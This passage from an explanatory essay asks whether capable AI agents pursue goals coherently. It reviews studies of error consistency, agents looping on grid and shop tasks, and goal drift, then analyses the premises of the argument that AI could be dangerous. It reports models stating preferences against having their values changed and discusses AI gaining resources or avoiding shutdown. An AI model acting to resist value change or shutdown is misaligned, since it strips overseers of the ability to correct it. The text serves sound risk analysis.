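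The effect of model size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The results on easy questions show that larger models don't always score as less coherent, as the arithmetic above might suggest given that they make fewer errors.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their experiments provide little evidence about wrong goals that come from training, because the researchers chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe that the training objectives fitted these tasks well. Where an objective is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to become the main source of error in more capable models,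 as the other sources shrink.

They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Critics objected that people may call something coherent because it is simple. An oak tree seems coherent, but if we put it in a box with a lever that dispenses water, it won't pull the lever when it needs some. More intelligent beings also act in a wider range of situations, which gives them more chances to look inconsistent.

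### Going round in circles

Language-model agents sometimes do what the taxi passenger did. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent could see only the four squares next to it, but kept a record of those it had already seen. The researchers also tested the models in a simulated online shop.

| Model | Reached the goal on the grid | Grid runs with a loop | Shop runs with a loop |
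|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 81% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 33% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58% | 42% | 29% |

A loop here means alternating between two actions, such as left, right, left, right. The larger Qwen model looped less than the smaller one on the grid but more in the shop, where it often kept browsing until it ran out of time. All three models are far less capable than the best systems of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, though they do show that a larger model can be more repetitive.

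An agent can loop and still be coherent if only reaching the goal matters. With no obstacles, it can cross the grid in at most eight moves, so it could waste sixteen and still arrive in time. Looping until it fails is incoherent if the agent wanted to reach the goal and knew a better way.

To look for that knowledge inside the models, Luo and colleagues trained a linear formula to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how far each move would leave it from the goal, given the squares it had seen. On 34% to 58% of the grid decisions they examined, the formula identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of cases.

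This comes close to the internal conflict that Grace's argument requires. When Luo and colleagues changed the models' internal activity in a way that natural differences in value do, the models made better choices. Qwen2.5-32B's average score in the shop rose from 0.36 to 0.45 out of 1. But the researchers chose what the formula should estimate, so the formula shows that a model has useful information about reaching the goal, not that the model wants to reach it. They also treated unseen squares as free of obstacles, so a model that expected an obstacle might have had a reason to choose differently.

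Mistakes in longer tasks are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in failed attempts at programming and computer tasks. About 69% were faults in acting or planning, and agents rarely noticed and undid their first mistake. An agent that leaves a mistake in place may still be acting sensibly on a false belief that the earlier step worked, so we would have to know what it believed before calling it incoherent.

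*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift* as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main goal. For example, an agent may keep searching for information it already has, or an agent that checks other agents' work may reject good answers because it is trying to be certain. But changing a subgoal is often the right response to new information, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no standard way to distinguish acceptable adaptation from drift. A standard would have to specify which new information counts as a change in the situation.

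### From coherence to danger

Suppose training eventually removes most of these inconsistencies. An argument that the resulting AI would be dangerous would still need several other premises.

The first is that the system has goals of its own that last from one task to the next. Training for success can make a system's choices consistent with whatever goal its users give it, without giving it any goal when users supply none. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' stated preferences were less favourable to having their values changed. But since stated preferences vary with the setting and seem to have little effect on effort, this finding is weak evidence that the models would act to protect their values.

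The goals must also concern the distant future. A system that cares only about giving a good answer to the current question, or about never deceiving anyone, can be perfectly coherent without any plans for next year. There is commercial pressure toward longer-term goals, because agents must keep track of a goal for longer to finish longer tasks. But a system can complete a week-long programming project without caring what happens to the world afterwards.

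Even a lasting goal about the future is dangerous only if it conflicts with what people want, the system could advance it by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, and the system can prevail over people's efforts to stop it. Whether the goal conflicts with what people want depends on its content, which coherence does not determine.

The argument that AI could be dangerous does not assume perfect coherence. People and governments often work against their own aims, yet they have transformed the world at the expense of other species. A very capable AI system with lasting goals could do the same even if it wasted much of its effort. Evidence that such systems remain somewhat incoherent would therefore be only modestly reassuring. Unpredictable failures can also do serious harm, even when they serve no goal.
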